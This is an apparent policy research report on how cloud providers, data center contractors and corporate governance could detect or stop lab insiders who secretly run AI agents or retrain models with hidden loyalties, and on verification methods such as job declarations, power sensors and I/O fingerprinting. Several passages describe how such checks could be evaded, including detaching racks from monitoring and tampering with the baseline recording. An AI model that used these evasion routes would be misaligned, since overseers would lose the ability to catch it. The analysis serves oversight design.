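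Microsoft probably could not repeat its 2023 role in the same way, because its contract makes up only about a third of OpenAI's known cloud deals. A cutoff by Microsoft would still hurt OpenAI, but OpenAI could continue its most important work with other cloud providers.

Hiring the staff would also cost far more than in 2023. Investors were preparing to value OpenAI at $86 billion when the board fired Altman, and they valued it at $500 billion in October 2025. If the cost of matching employees' pay and shares rose in proportion, Microsoft's cost would have risen from $25 billion to roughly $145 billion, which even Microsoft might hesitate to offer over a weekend.

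Microsoft has kept its license to use what OpenAI builds, but it has lost much of its control over OpenAI's compute and, with it, much of its power to stop OpenAI. That control was more useful than the license as a check on OpenAI's insiders.

Other companies could now do what Microsoft did. If OpenAI's board dismissed a chief executive today, he could approach several suppliers with enough compute for him to start again. Only one would need to agree, so a board trying to keep him from that compute would have to persuade all of them to refuse.

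## What changes when labs direct their own data centers

Microsoft had leverage over OpenAI in 2023 partly because it ran the computers OpenAI used. Anthropic and OpenAI are now planning sites that they or their contractors would run. Journalists often call such a site a lab's "own data center", but the phrase can mean anything from owning the building to being its only tenant. An insider's freedom to act there would depend on which parts of the site the lab controls and which it leaves to other companies.

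### Seven layers of control

A data center has at least seven layers, and a different company can control each one:

| Layer | What its controller can see | What its controller can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Construction work and deliveries | Very little, short of suing to end the lease |
| Power | The site's total electricity use, minute by minute | The whole site, once its batteries and generators run out |
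| Building | Power and heat in each hall, and who comes in | One hall, or the whole site |
| Chips | Deliveries, faults and orders for spare parts | New deliveries and repairs |
| Daily operation | Which racks are busy or broken | Any rack, by unplugging it |
| Management software | Every job, the login that started it, and readings from each machine | One job, one login or everything |
| Finance | Rent, loan payments and the lab's accounts | New loans and, after a default, the lab's use of the chips or building |

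Only a data center's management software lets someone stop one job without stopping the others. It also provides most of the evidence about what the machines are doing. In an ordinary cloud, the cloud company controls at least the base layer of this software, so a lab that takes over the software removes more of the outside check on its insiders than a lab that buys the land.

### Abilene

Abilene was the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's largest building program. OpenAI controls less of the site than the publicity suggests. Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own it and raised $15 billion in debt and equity for it, according to a news report that Siegler quotes in the newsletter Spyglass. JPMorgan helped with the financing, according to Asplund's *Unmentioned Stargate partner*. Primary Digital Infrastructure also joined the venture, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn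 for OpenAI’s Stargate DC in Texas*.

Even the land may have a different owner. Data Center Observer, an online directory whose entries are still provisional, lists Lancium as the owner of the land and electrical infrastructure, and VoltaGrid as the operator of a roughly 700-megawatt gas power plant at the site.

Oracle leases the Abilene site and agreed to buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for it, then lease the computing power to OpenAI. The Stargate company, which OpenAI founded with SoftBank, Oracle and an Abu Dhabi investment fund, had put no money into the site at the time of the report Siegler quotes.

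At Abilene, OpenAI decides what to run on the chips and whether to rent more. O'Brien (2026) reported that in March 2026 Microsoft took over a neighboring project that OpenAI had declined. But any AI agents that an OpenAI executive secretly ran at Abilene would be on machines that Oracle owns and presumably manages. Oracle should therefore have much the same readings as any cloud company that leases a whole site to one customer, and it should be able to disable a login.

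### Colossus

xAI controlled much more of its first large site. In 2024 it turned a disused Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into Colossus, and Musk said that the work took 122 days. The first 100,000 Nvidia GPUs needed more electricity than the local utility could supply in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines, and later large batteries. xAI bought the chips, chose the network that joined them and ran the software.

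A second site, Colossus II, soon followed. The two sites span Tennessee and Mississippi and have more than a gigawatt of computing power, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Outside investors paid for some of the later chips and leased them to xAI, but xAI still ran them.

The first site was hard to use even under the lab's own control. According to a Bloomberg report summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), engineers had trouble linking it to two other campuses more than 10 miles away because of network delays. Aging network equipment and a mix of Nvidia chip generations made matters worse. The newer sites use a single generation, and in May 2026 SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, according to its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026).

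xAI directed its Colossus 1 data center itself. Until SpaceX bought xAI and rented out the site, probably no other company could have seen which jobs xAI's staff were running there, or stopped one of them. Outsiders could still check the power supply. In spring 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the site's 35 turbines were on. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal campaign group, then published aerial thermal images showing at least 33 giving off heat. But nobody could tell from the turbines whether the chips were training Grok or doing an insider's private work.

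### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct falls between these two. Anthropic leases the chips, and contractors run the sites that house them. Forlini reports that Anthropic's partners also secure the land, power and buildings, and that the rent is $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Most of that is probably for chips, because Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and data center contracts run for 20.

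The prospectus describes Anthropic's strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments." Accelerators are chips for AI work. Anthropic has used four families of them, so it can wait until the building is ready and choose from those that are cheap and available then.

Anthropic's move toward directing its own data centers grew out of the $50 billion program it announced with Fluidstack in November 2025. *Anthropic commits $50B to its new data center plan* (Gülen, 2025) quoted the company's promise of sites "custom built for Anthropic". By June 2026 Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease data centers in the United States and was planning to operate sites itself, according to Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*.

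The companies between Anthropic and its machines differ from deal to deal. In the first program, the main one is Fluidstack, which leases the buildings from their developers. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI infrastructure, thinks Fluidstack also installs and operates the chips, networks and storage, but he marks this with a question mark. If he is right, Fluidstack's staff could disconnect a suspicious group of servers and might be able to collect readings from them. Anthropic would also find it hard to replace Fluidstack, which holds the lease at Lake Mariner for an initial ten years.

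In August, Anthropic announced a second arrangement, called Theseus Infrastructure. Funds managed by Macquarie, an Australian financial group, will own it together with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Theseus will "develop, operate and lease" data centers for Anthropic, according to Macquarie (2026). Operating a data center may mean only looking after its power, cooling and security, in which case Anthropic or another contractor would run the servers.

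The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported that Anthropic was discussing leasing up to 1 gigawatt of data center capacity directly from a developer majority-owned by the investment firm Apollo. If Anthropic held the lease itself, it could dismiss whoever ran the machines without losing the building.

The three cases compare as follows, with the Fluidstack sites standing for Anthropic Direct:

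| Layer | Abilene | Colossus 1 under xAI | Anthropic's Fluidstack sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium, reportedly | xAI, on a former factory site | Developers such as TeraWulf and Hut 8 |
| Power | On-site gas plant and the grid | Local utility, and turbines that xAI brought in | Developers' grid connections |
| Building | Crusoe and Blue Owl, leased to Oracle | xAI | Developers' project companies, leased to Fluidstack |
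| Chips | Oracle | Mostly xAI | AI XPV Platform, leased to Anthropic |
| Daily operation | Crusoe for the building, Oracle for the machines | xAI | Fluidstack |
| Management software | Oracle for the base layer, OpenAI for its own jobs | xAI | Anthropic, perhaps with Fluidstack |
| Finance | Blue Owl, JPMorgan and Oracle | xAI's investors and lenders | Bond investors, with support from Google and Broadcom |

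### What outsiders could still notice

Suppose Anthropic runs all the management software at one of its direct sites. No outside company would then have the machine readings that might expose secret retraining, or be able to suspend a login. The board would also lose an independent source of records. If it suspected an executive and asked what had been running, the answer would come from software that the executive's own staff maintain.

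The power supplier would still measure the data center's electricity use. The executive's 5,000 secret agents would need 50,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 40 megawatts on chips as efficient as those at Abilene. That is only 5% of Abilene's 824 megawatts. But the agents would take nearly a quarter of the power at Abernathy, Texas, a much smaller site in the Fluidstack program that Epoch AI lists at 168 megawatts.

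Even there, the meter would show a jump only if the chips had been idle. They were probably already in use, because Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment".

People on the site might be a better check than the meter. Lockwood's notes list 800 permanent jobs in Anthropic's original plan with Fluidstack. If each person works 40 hours a week, about 190 are on duty at any moment across all the sites, many of them presumably guards, electricians and technicians. They could not tell what a computing job was for, but they might notice an odd instruction, such as an order to take some racks off the lab's normal network, which an insider might give to escape the lab's own monitoring. The obvious person for a suspicious technician to tell would be a manager whose company depends on the lab.

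Chip suppliers hear about faults and receive orders for spare parts, but they learn little from these about how a lab is using its working chips. Lenders learn even less. They follow construction, deliveries and payments, and an insider has good reason to let the lab keep paying its rent.

Anyone can also monitor data centers using satellite images. Epoch AI dated the opening of Abilene's buildings partly by checking such images for cooling equipment and counting parked cars. This is a good way to estimate how much computing a lab has, but it would help outsiders find a secret data center more easily than secret work in a known one.

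### What outsiders could still stop

The power supplier can act fastest, but not precisely. Epoch AI puts each of Abilene's eight buildings at about 103 megawatts, so whoever controls the switches might be able to shut down one building at a time. Even if all the agents were in the same building, stopping the 50,000 H100-equivalents that the executive was using would mean shutting down roughly 127,000.

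A power company wouldn't want to do this on suspicion either. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's planned sites will rely on their own gas plants, and that Anthropic will pay for the fuel. Some of Anthropic's power and data center contracts also require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. A supplier with a 20-year contract like that has as little financial reason to ask questions as a cloud company with a guaranteed minimum.

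If a chip supplier refused to work with a lab, the refusal would take effect far too slowly to check the lab's insiders. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, faults in the GPUs and their memory interrupted the work about 200 times in 54 days. If every one of those faults had ruined a GPU that was never repaired or replaced, Meta would have lost about 8% of its GPUs in a year. Withholding new chips would take even longer to have an effect, because Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available.

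Lenders have some influence while they still have money to pay out. Epoch AI reports that investors are paying $34.5 billion for Anthropic's TPUs in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. If they could stop after the fifth stage, Anthropic would get no more racks from the deal, but it would keep running the ones it had. Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold, but only if Anthropic defaulted.

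So most of the outsiders who remain could stop a whole site or slow its growth, but are unlikely to discover a reason to. The main exception is a contractor such as Fluidstack, if it does operate the machines. Its staff would be the closest equivalent to a cloud company's engineers, but a contractor at a dedicated site is there to do what the lab asks, whereas a cloud company has many customers and its own rules about what they may do.

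Outside companies would be more useful once somebody had evidence. If an engineer exposed the executive's agents, a judge could order Oracle to disable particular logins at Abilene, and Oracle could comply without help from anyone at OpenAI. At a site where Anthropic ran the software, the judge would have to send that order to Anthropic, and the executive's own staff might be responsible for carrying it out. If Anthropic didn't comply, the judge could order the power company to cut off the building's power.

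### Why labs want the control

The first reason is to save money. 22V Research (2026), which writes for investors, puts recent cloud deals for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips at about $16 million per megawatt a year, compared with $2 million for a building that has power but no chips. The real saving is much smaller, since the lab then has to lease the chips. According to Epoch AI, investors are lending $34.5 billion for a little over a gigawatt of TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. These figures suggest the chips might cost roughly $7 million per megawatt a year before interest, or $9 million with the building.

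Interest, electricity and staff would add to the cost, and TPUs are different chips from Nvidia's, so the comparison is rough. The saving could still be large.

Labs also want machines sooner. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI turned to Oracle for Abilene because it was dissatisfied with the capacity available from Microsoft. In *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, Vaughan writes that Anthropic has been pressing its partners to speed up about $530 billion of data center leases because every server it plugs in earlier "could be wildly profitable". Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic also says in its amended prospectus that the direct sites should let it replace the expensive short-term compute it buys when demand is high.

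A third reason is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic. The Information described the talks with Apollo's developer as part of a major effort to rely less on cloud providers. But Anthropic will still depend on Google, which designs the TPUs in the Fluidstack program and backs Fluidstack's rent. According to Baltimore Star, Anthropic has also discussed getting Google's financial support for its own leases.

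Security is a fourth possible reason. Habryka worried that a senior executive at a cloud company could order a team to take the weights of Anthropic's Claude. At a direct site, no rival's employees need access to the machines. Fluidstack's staff might, but Fluidstack has no frontier lab that could use a stolen model. However, it is a young company, and a foreign spy agency might find it easier to get into than Google.

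A lab's security gain depends on which models it moves to data centers it directs. As long as Anthropic serves a model from Amazon's and Google's clouds, the weights stay on those clouds' machines, and keeping a copy at a better-protected site doesn't make the cloud copies safer. The lab loses its outside observer much sooner, because an insider could move secret work to a data center the lab directs on the day it opened.

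The gain in protection from theft and the loss of outside scrutiny are both greatest for unreleased models. A careful lab would keep its most dangerous model at its most secure site, where no rival could reach it but the fewest outsiders could notice an executive misusing it.

For now, this is probably a good trade. Rivals and foreign governments have reason to steal a frontier model, whereas a plot to seize power depends on AI that may not exist yet. And if a cloud company would miss seven plots out of eight, losing it as an observer matters little. The trade gets worse as AI improves, because a more capable model makes a plot more likely to succeed. A lab that had moved its research to data centers it directed years earlier, for good reasons, would have no outside observer when it most needed one.

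### How far the shift has gone

Very little of this has happened yet. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives Anthropic's total capacity as 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 in 2026, rising to 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. The five Fluidstack sites will have a combined 1.43 gigawatts when finished, but many of the racks have yet to arrive.

In August, Epoch AI expected lenders to have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion in loans by summer 2027, enough for about 0.7 gigawatts. If the racks arrive steadily, about a third of that capacity, or 200 to 250 megawatts, should be in place by early December 2026. That would be about 5% of Anthropic's capacity.

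The share should grow. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a 20-year Anthropic lease of about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. That lease and the five Fluidstack sites total 1.83 gigawatts, or 12% of what Anthropic expects to have in 2028. If the talks with Apollo's developer produce the full gigawatt, the share rises to 19%. The true figure could be well above that, since Anthropic has not disclosed the size of the Theseus sites, and Lockwood lists a possible extra gigawatt at River Bend, one of the Fluidstack sites, in Louisiana.

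The share is in a similar range when measured by spending. The $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic Direct is 14% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had promised to pay as of its November 2 filing. This probably understates the share too, because the rent seems to leave out most of the cost of buildings and power.

Much of the new capacity could also arrive late. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the amended prospectus warns that if Anthropic's partners cannot borrow on good terms, the company's capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

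OpenAI has moved less toward directing its own data centers, at least in machines that are already running. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and will own those at a later Stargate site in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the later site will be five times as powerful by the end of 2028. OpenAI's largest project of its own is the 10-gigawatt campus that Deutscher reported in August, and most of it is still only planned.

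The signals about what OpenAI will do next conflict. In August, Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* described a move away from Stargate toward leasing from clouds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, reports that in October OpenAI put Uday Ruddarraju, who had run infrastructure at xAI, in charge of its compute and data center units. His appointment suggests that OpenAI does not plan to leave all of this work to cloud companies.

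Cloud companies will therefore probably run most of both labs' machines for at least the next two years, but an insider does not need most of them. The executive's 5,000 agents would need about 40 megawatts, and Anthropic's direct sites probably already have several times that much power.

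## When the lab and the compute owner are one company

Google, Meta and SpaceX each own both an AI lab and the computers it uses. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have long belonged to companies with enormous data centers, and xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Amazon and Microsoft also develop models, but they matter more to frontier AI as suppliers of compute to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Because these companies have no outside compute supplier, only an insider's colleagues can notice secret work and try to stop it. They can see much more than a supplier could, but they may report to the insider or to the same boss.

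### Who divides up the machines

More is public about Google than about the other two. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that he sets aside an hour a week to allocate AI compute, and that he can see how much each project and team is using. The cloud division makes its own plans, and Pichai called any capacity promised to a customer "sacrosanct".

EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports an October statement that DeepMind's frontier research gets first call on Google's compute, even at the expense of cloud sales. In August, according to a Tencent News summary, SemiAnalysis had described nearly the opposite, with the Gemini team and Google Cloud fighting over compute quotas and Cloud winning. Both accounts could be partly right, since DeepMind can only have first call on machines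 that Google has not already promised to customers. The rivalry matters for catching insiders mainly because it gives each division a reason to track the other's chip use.

Google also changed DeepMind's leadership in August. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, stopped running the lab and became its chairman. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had moved to California, where Google has its headquarters. Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Pichai, according to 凤凰网. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) described new concerns that DeepMind was losing its autonomy. Google's managers can now supervise the lab's staff more closely, which should make it harder for a DeepMind team to hide something. But DeepMind was probably better able to refuse an improper order from Google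 when it had a powerful leader of its own.

Some people have influence outside the reporting lines. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has no management title in Alphabet's list of directors, but Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, cites two people who say that he had been urging key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini. If Brin asked a researcher for machines, the researcher might not check whether he had the authority to do so.

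Meta has published much less. Its annual letter to shareholders, Meta (2026), mentions a Meta Compute team and says that one of the team's leaders, Dina Powell McCormick, has joined top management. The people who supply the machines therefore have a senior representative outside the research lab. If they disagreed with the lab, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, would presumably decide.

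At SpaceX, Elon Musk seems to set the priorities himself. Faisal relays a New York Times report that Musk told staff to judge a chip by the money it earns rather than its benchmark scores. Udinmwen adds that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, which makes images and video.

### Who could refuse the chief executive

All three companies have a class of shares with ten votes each, which lets founders control the company while owning less than half of it:

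| Company | Chief executive | Founders' votes | Who could remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 52.7% together | The board, or Page and Brin together |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, about 61% | The board on paper, but Zuckerberg can replace the board |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Musk, about 82.4% | Only Musk |

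Musk's figure comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and describes the company just after its share offering. He is also chairman and chief technical officer. Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX* puts his ownership stake at 48.4%. Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him from his posts, and he controls those votes. A letter from fund overseers, quoted in Fortune (2026), points out that "as a mathematical matter" Musk would have to vote against himself to be fired.

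Nasdaq normally requires most of a company's directors to be independent, but it exempts companies that one person controls. SpaceX intends to use some of the exemptions open to it. It must still have an independent audit committee, which could investigate Musk but not dismiss him.

Zuckerberg holds 61% of Meta's votes with roughly 13% of its shares, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Another proposal asked Meta to give every share one vote. Management replied that a lead independent director and independent committees already ensure oversight, according to Boardroom Alpha, a company that tracks boards. Those directors can ask Zuckerberg difficult questions, but he has enough votes to remove them at the next annual meeting.

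Alphabet is different because the founders who control it do not run it. If Pichai misused Google's AI, the board could dismiss him. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists seven of its ten directors as independent, including the chair. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone, so the other shareholders could in principle outvote either founder, but not both together.

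Alphabet's audit committee also oversees risks to the company's infrastructure, "particularly reliability, business continuity, and capacity". That probably covers whether there are enough working machines, not what they are used for. But the committee could ask for the team-by-team figures that Pichai reviews and compare them with the projects the board knows about.

Outside shareholders have little power at Alphabet or Meta. All ten shareholder proposals failed at Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, including one, listed by Boardroom Alpha, on how the board oversees AI. A proposal to give every share one vote won 31% of all votes but an estimated 96% of those not cast by insiders. Meta's shareholders also rejected a series of proposals from outside investors, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI*.

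Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder, so their boards could dismiss a chief executive more easily.

Every listed company also has outside financial auditors. They may check that the company's chips exist and are valued properly, but they would not normally ask what the chips were computing.

### A team that hides from its own company

Suppose a small team at Google secretly retrains a model that is about to be released. Google's security staff could find out which employee started the job and read the team's code, because Google issues the logins and owns the code. An outside supplier would struggle to do either, and would also have a customer's privacy to protect. If Google's staff discovered the retraining, they could block the team's logins without disrupting anyone else's work.

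Google also has people outside DeepMind who could notice if insiders there misused compute. Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* notes from Kurian's keynote that Google runs its own products on the same infrastructure as Google Cloud. Presumably, then, not all the staff who maintain that infrastructure report to the head of DeepMind.

The cloud division has a financial reason to question how other divisions use chips. An outside supplier with a guaranteed minimum gets the same rent however the lab uses its chips, but Google Cloud loses a sale whenever another division wastes chips that could have been rented to customers. In June, Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX about $3,800 a month per GPU. At that price, the 50,000 H100-equivalents needed to run 5,000 agents in secret would be worth roughly $190 million a month. A mid-level manager would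 find it hard to justify a project of that size without showing results.

The retraining is easier to hide. Using 800 servers with eight GPUs each for a week would cost less than $6 million at the same price, which could easily go unnoticed in a large research budget. Security staff would be more likely to catch it than finance staff, as long as the team doing the retraining did not keep the only log of it.

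A company that let its lab manage both the training jobs and the records of them would be making a mistake similar to the one Barings Bank made. Nick Leeson, a Barings trader in Singapore, also ran the office that recorded his trades. He used it to hide his losses until they destroyed the bank in 1995.

Even a company that can see all the activity on its own systems may not check it in time. American prosecutors say that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account in May 2022. Google did not discover his uploads until December 2023. The case involved documents rather than the use of chips, but it is a reason not to assume that Google would quickly catch a dishonest engineer.

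xAI had a case closer to the secret retraining. In May 2025 somebody there bypassed the company's review process and changed the instructions that Grok follows on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and users noticed within hours. The change required no training, so it would not have shown up in readings from the chips. It was also clumsy. Users would have had nothing to notice if the person had given Grok a loyalty that stayed hidden until it was useful.

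### A chief executive who controls the company

The 5,000 agents would take about 3% of the compute that DeepMind was using at the end of 2025. A controlling chief executive could approve a confidential project, limit it to a few trusted employees, and tell the cloud division that it had priority. He would not have to hide the agents from the people who allocate machines, and security staff would find an authorized job. If the head of the cloud division complained about losing $190 million a month, the complaint would go to the same chief executive.

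The chief executive could likewise order a last-minute retraining of a model and give an innocent reason, such as fixing a safety problem. The company's records might accurately show when the training took place and who did it, but he would have the authority to decide whether anything was wrong.

When the lab and the compute owner are one company, a board that suspected the chief executive would have no outside supplier to ask for a separate copy of the records. It would have to rely on employees who answer to him, but an investigation could still succeed. In 2002, internal auditors at the American telecoms company WorldCom found that its finance chief had hidden billions of dollars of costs. They told the board's audit committee, and the board fired him. Alphabet's directors could likewise fire Pichai. SpaceX's directors could uncover just as much about Musk and still be unable to remove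 him, but they could resign, warn the public or go to the police.

Ordinary employees can also refuse. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew it. But in 2024 the company fired about 50 workers over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Both groups knew about the contracts they opposed, but a chief executive with a secret project would try to hide it from anyone likely to protest. AI agents would reduce the number of people who had to know about it.

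Some invented odds illustrate how much the insider's rank matters. Suppose colleagues notice 70% of secret projects. If a mid-level team is responsible, the company intervenes in 90% of the cases noticed and acts in time in 80% of those, so it stops about half of the projects. If a controlling chief executive is responsible, colleagues dare to intervene in only 10% of the cases they notice and succeed in half of those, so they stop about one project in 30. An outside owner that stopped one project in eight, whoever ran them, would be worse than the company at stopping the team but better at stopping the chief executive.

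Forethought believes senior executives are the greatest insider threat. If that is right, better protection against mid-level staff does not make up for the loss of an outside compute owner, at least where one person controls the company.

### Rivals that rent to each other

In 2026 the line between labs that rent their machines and labs that own them blurred. SpaceX trains its own models while renting machines to Anthropic and Google, and at Colossus II it trains Grok alongside Anthropic's work. Google supplies machines to Anthropic and Meta. In his Cheeky Pint interview, Pichai named SpaceX and Anthropic among Google's investments. Google is therefore a customer, shareholder and competitor of SpaceX, and a supplier, shareholder and competitor of Anthropic.

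Renting from SpaceX gives Google at most a limited version of the outside observer it otherwise lacks, because SpaceX can observe only the machines it rents to Google, and a Google insider has plenty of others to use. The rented machines may not run DeepMind's research. EconoTimes reports that Google leased short-term capacity over the past year to help some of its cloud customers. If the SpaceX machines serve that purpose, any activity SpaceX observes might be those customers' rather than DeepMind's.

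Anthropic has far fewer places to hide work from its suppliers because it owns so little hardware. SpaceX, a rival that supplies a large part of Anthropic's compute, develops frontier models itself. Its engineers would probably be better than a property company's technicians at recognizing unusual AI work, and they would have more reason to look. But SpaceX might prefer to copy what it found rather than report it, and if it did report a problem, Anthropic's board might suspect it of trying to cause trouble for a competitor.

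Tenants can also limit what the owner's insiders do. Anthropic presumably cannot see what SpaceX runs on the machines next to its own at Colossus II, but it would notice if it lost machines it was paying for. The more capacity SpaceX rents out, the less Musk can divert to a secret project without a customer complaining. If the customers left, Musk could put hundreds of thousands of GPUs to a new use without telling anybody outside SpaceX.

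### Rules for a company that supplies itself

Heim and colleagues foresaw part of this problem, and their definition of a compute provider includes companies such as Meta that mostly supply compute to themselves. They argue that a company should not be able to escape oversight by classing its own compute use as "internal provisions" or by failing to list itself as a customer. Under such a rule, Google would have to keep the same records about DeepMind as about Anthropic, and show them to regulators when required.

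Without this rule, oversight would give labs and compute owners a reason to merge. But the rule does not make a compute owner independent of a lab in the same company. Heim and colleagues place the duties on the legal entity that owns and operates the data centers, so Google would be reporting on itself. Self-reporting should work reasonably well against a mid-level team, because Google's managers would want to know what the team was doing.

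A reporting requirement would be a weaker check on a chief executive, who could order staff to leave a secret project out of the report. But if the law made a false report a crime, the employees who prepared it would risk prosecution. Some who would have ignored an odd project might refuse to sign a false statement about it, and the chief executive would have to persuade or replace them.

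## What would make the check dependable

Most ideas for strengthening the check come from people who want rival governments to be able to verify each other's promises about AI. Inspectors in a rival country have to assume that everyone there is helping to cheat. Inspecting a lab is easier because most of the staff and directors are probably honest, although the person who answers the inspector's questions may be the dishonest one.

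### Declaring what the machines are for

Compute owners have the most trouble telling what a job is for, because authorized and unauthorized work can look identical. A lab could partly solve this by declaring every large internal job. Each declaration would state the model, the number of chips, the dates, the purpose, the person in charge and the person outside the project who approved it. An audit firm that reports to the lab's outside directors would compare the declarations with the compute owner's records.

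Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide such a system into two tasks: checking that the declared work is what the operator says it is, and checking that the machines did nothing else. For the second task, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest, in effect, that the inspector subtract the chip-hours of all the work that has passed inspection from the total the data center could have supplied. If too few chip-hours remain for a violation, the inspector does not need to know how they were used.

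For the first task, the inspector can rerun a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart consider this hard to arrange between countries, which would need computers that both sides trust. But they note that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, and a lab can give its own auditor much more access than one government would give another.

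Suppose a lab uses 1 million H100-equivalents, or 168 million chip-hours a week, and its auditor lets 2% go unexplained to allow for broken machines and logging errors. The executive's 5,000 secret agents need 8.4 million chip-hours a week, or 5% of the total. He could cut the number of agents to 2,000, which would use up the whole allowance. To keep all 5,000, he would have to report the chips as idle, which the owner's power readings would contradict, or report a research project that does not exist.

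A false declaration gives the auditor something specific to check. The auditor can ask who works on the project and what it has produced, or rerun 100 of the agents' sessions and find that many are about political strategy. A chief executive might persuade a loyal colleague to sign as the second person, but then one more person has to keep the secret.

The subtraction would not reveal the team that retrains a model. If the team uses 800 servers with eight GPUs each for a week, it needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, or 0.6% of the total, which is well within the 2%.

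Tracking the model works better here than tracking the chips. The auditor could take a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start and end of every declared training job, and the lab could agree to release only a model whose fingerprint matches one taken at the end of a job. A secretly retrained model would not match any of these, so the auditor could block its release even if nobody had noticed the retraining.

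The team would then have to declare the retraining under a false purpose, such as fixing the model's formatting, and hope the auditor missed the harmful examples in the training data. The team might well succeed. Lu (2025) points out in *Compute Monitoring* that some attacks depend on a small, precise change that monitoring compute cannot detect.

### One place for the totals

The subtraction only works if the auditor knows how many chips the lab has. A lab with four suppliers could instruct each of them to report the lab's weekly chip-hours directly to the audit firm, and allow only the outside directors to cancel that instruction.

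If an executive hired a small cloud company without telling the directors, that company would receive no such instruction. To close this gap, a law would have to require every large compute owner to report its biggest customers to one body and to find out who controls each customer.

Heim and colleagues proposed extending reporting to American customers that use enough compute for frontier models, including companies that supply their own. The reports could go to a regulator or to a private body legally bound to keep them secret.

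Pooled totals would mainly stop the executive from hiding machines. They would not expose his agents if the agents ran on machines the lab already had, because the total would be the same whether or not the agents were running.

### Readings that an insider cannot rewrite

An insider may be able to falsify the readings at a site where the lab runs the management software. One answer is to measure the chips from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software on the chip cannot alter such a sensor's readings.

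Kimpson recorded the operator's permitted work, inference and idling, and fitted a model to it. The model flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a longer test, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted inference, usually within about three seconds.

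The weak point is the recording of permitted work. The model sets its alarm threshold using a second such recording, which is 340 stretches long, or about 28 minutes. When Kimpson put 90 seconds of training into it, the model missed every stretch of one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm to warn the inspector. An insider would therefore try to be in charge on the day of the recording.

The method would also need a much lower false alarm rate before an owner could use it on a whole site. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate on each of the 325,000 GPUs in SpaceX's June contract with Anthropic, SpaceX would get about 37,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson tested only for hidden training. An executive's agents do inference, so they would look like permitted work.

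Sensors are worse at measuring how much hidden computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone set only a loose limit on the amount, but that the limit is much tighter if the inspector can also rerun the declared work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the cables instead. A device on every link between a data center and the outside world would compute a fingerprint of each piece of data that passes. The inspector would keep the fingerprints while the lab kept the data. Months later, the inspector could ask for any piece of data and check that it still matched its fingerprint. If the lab had falsified one piece in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one falsified piece.

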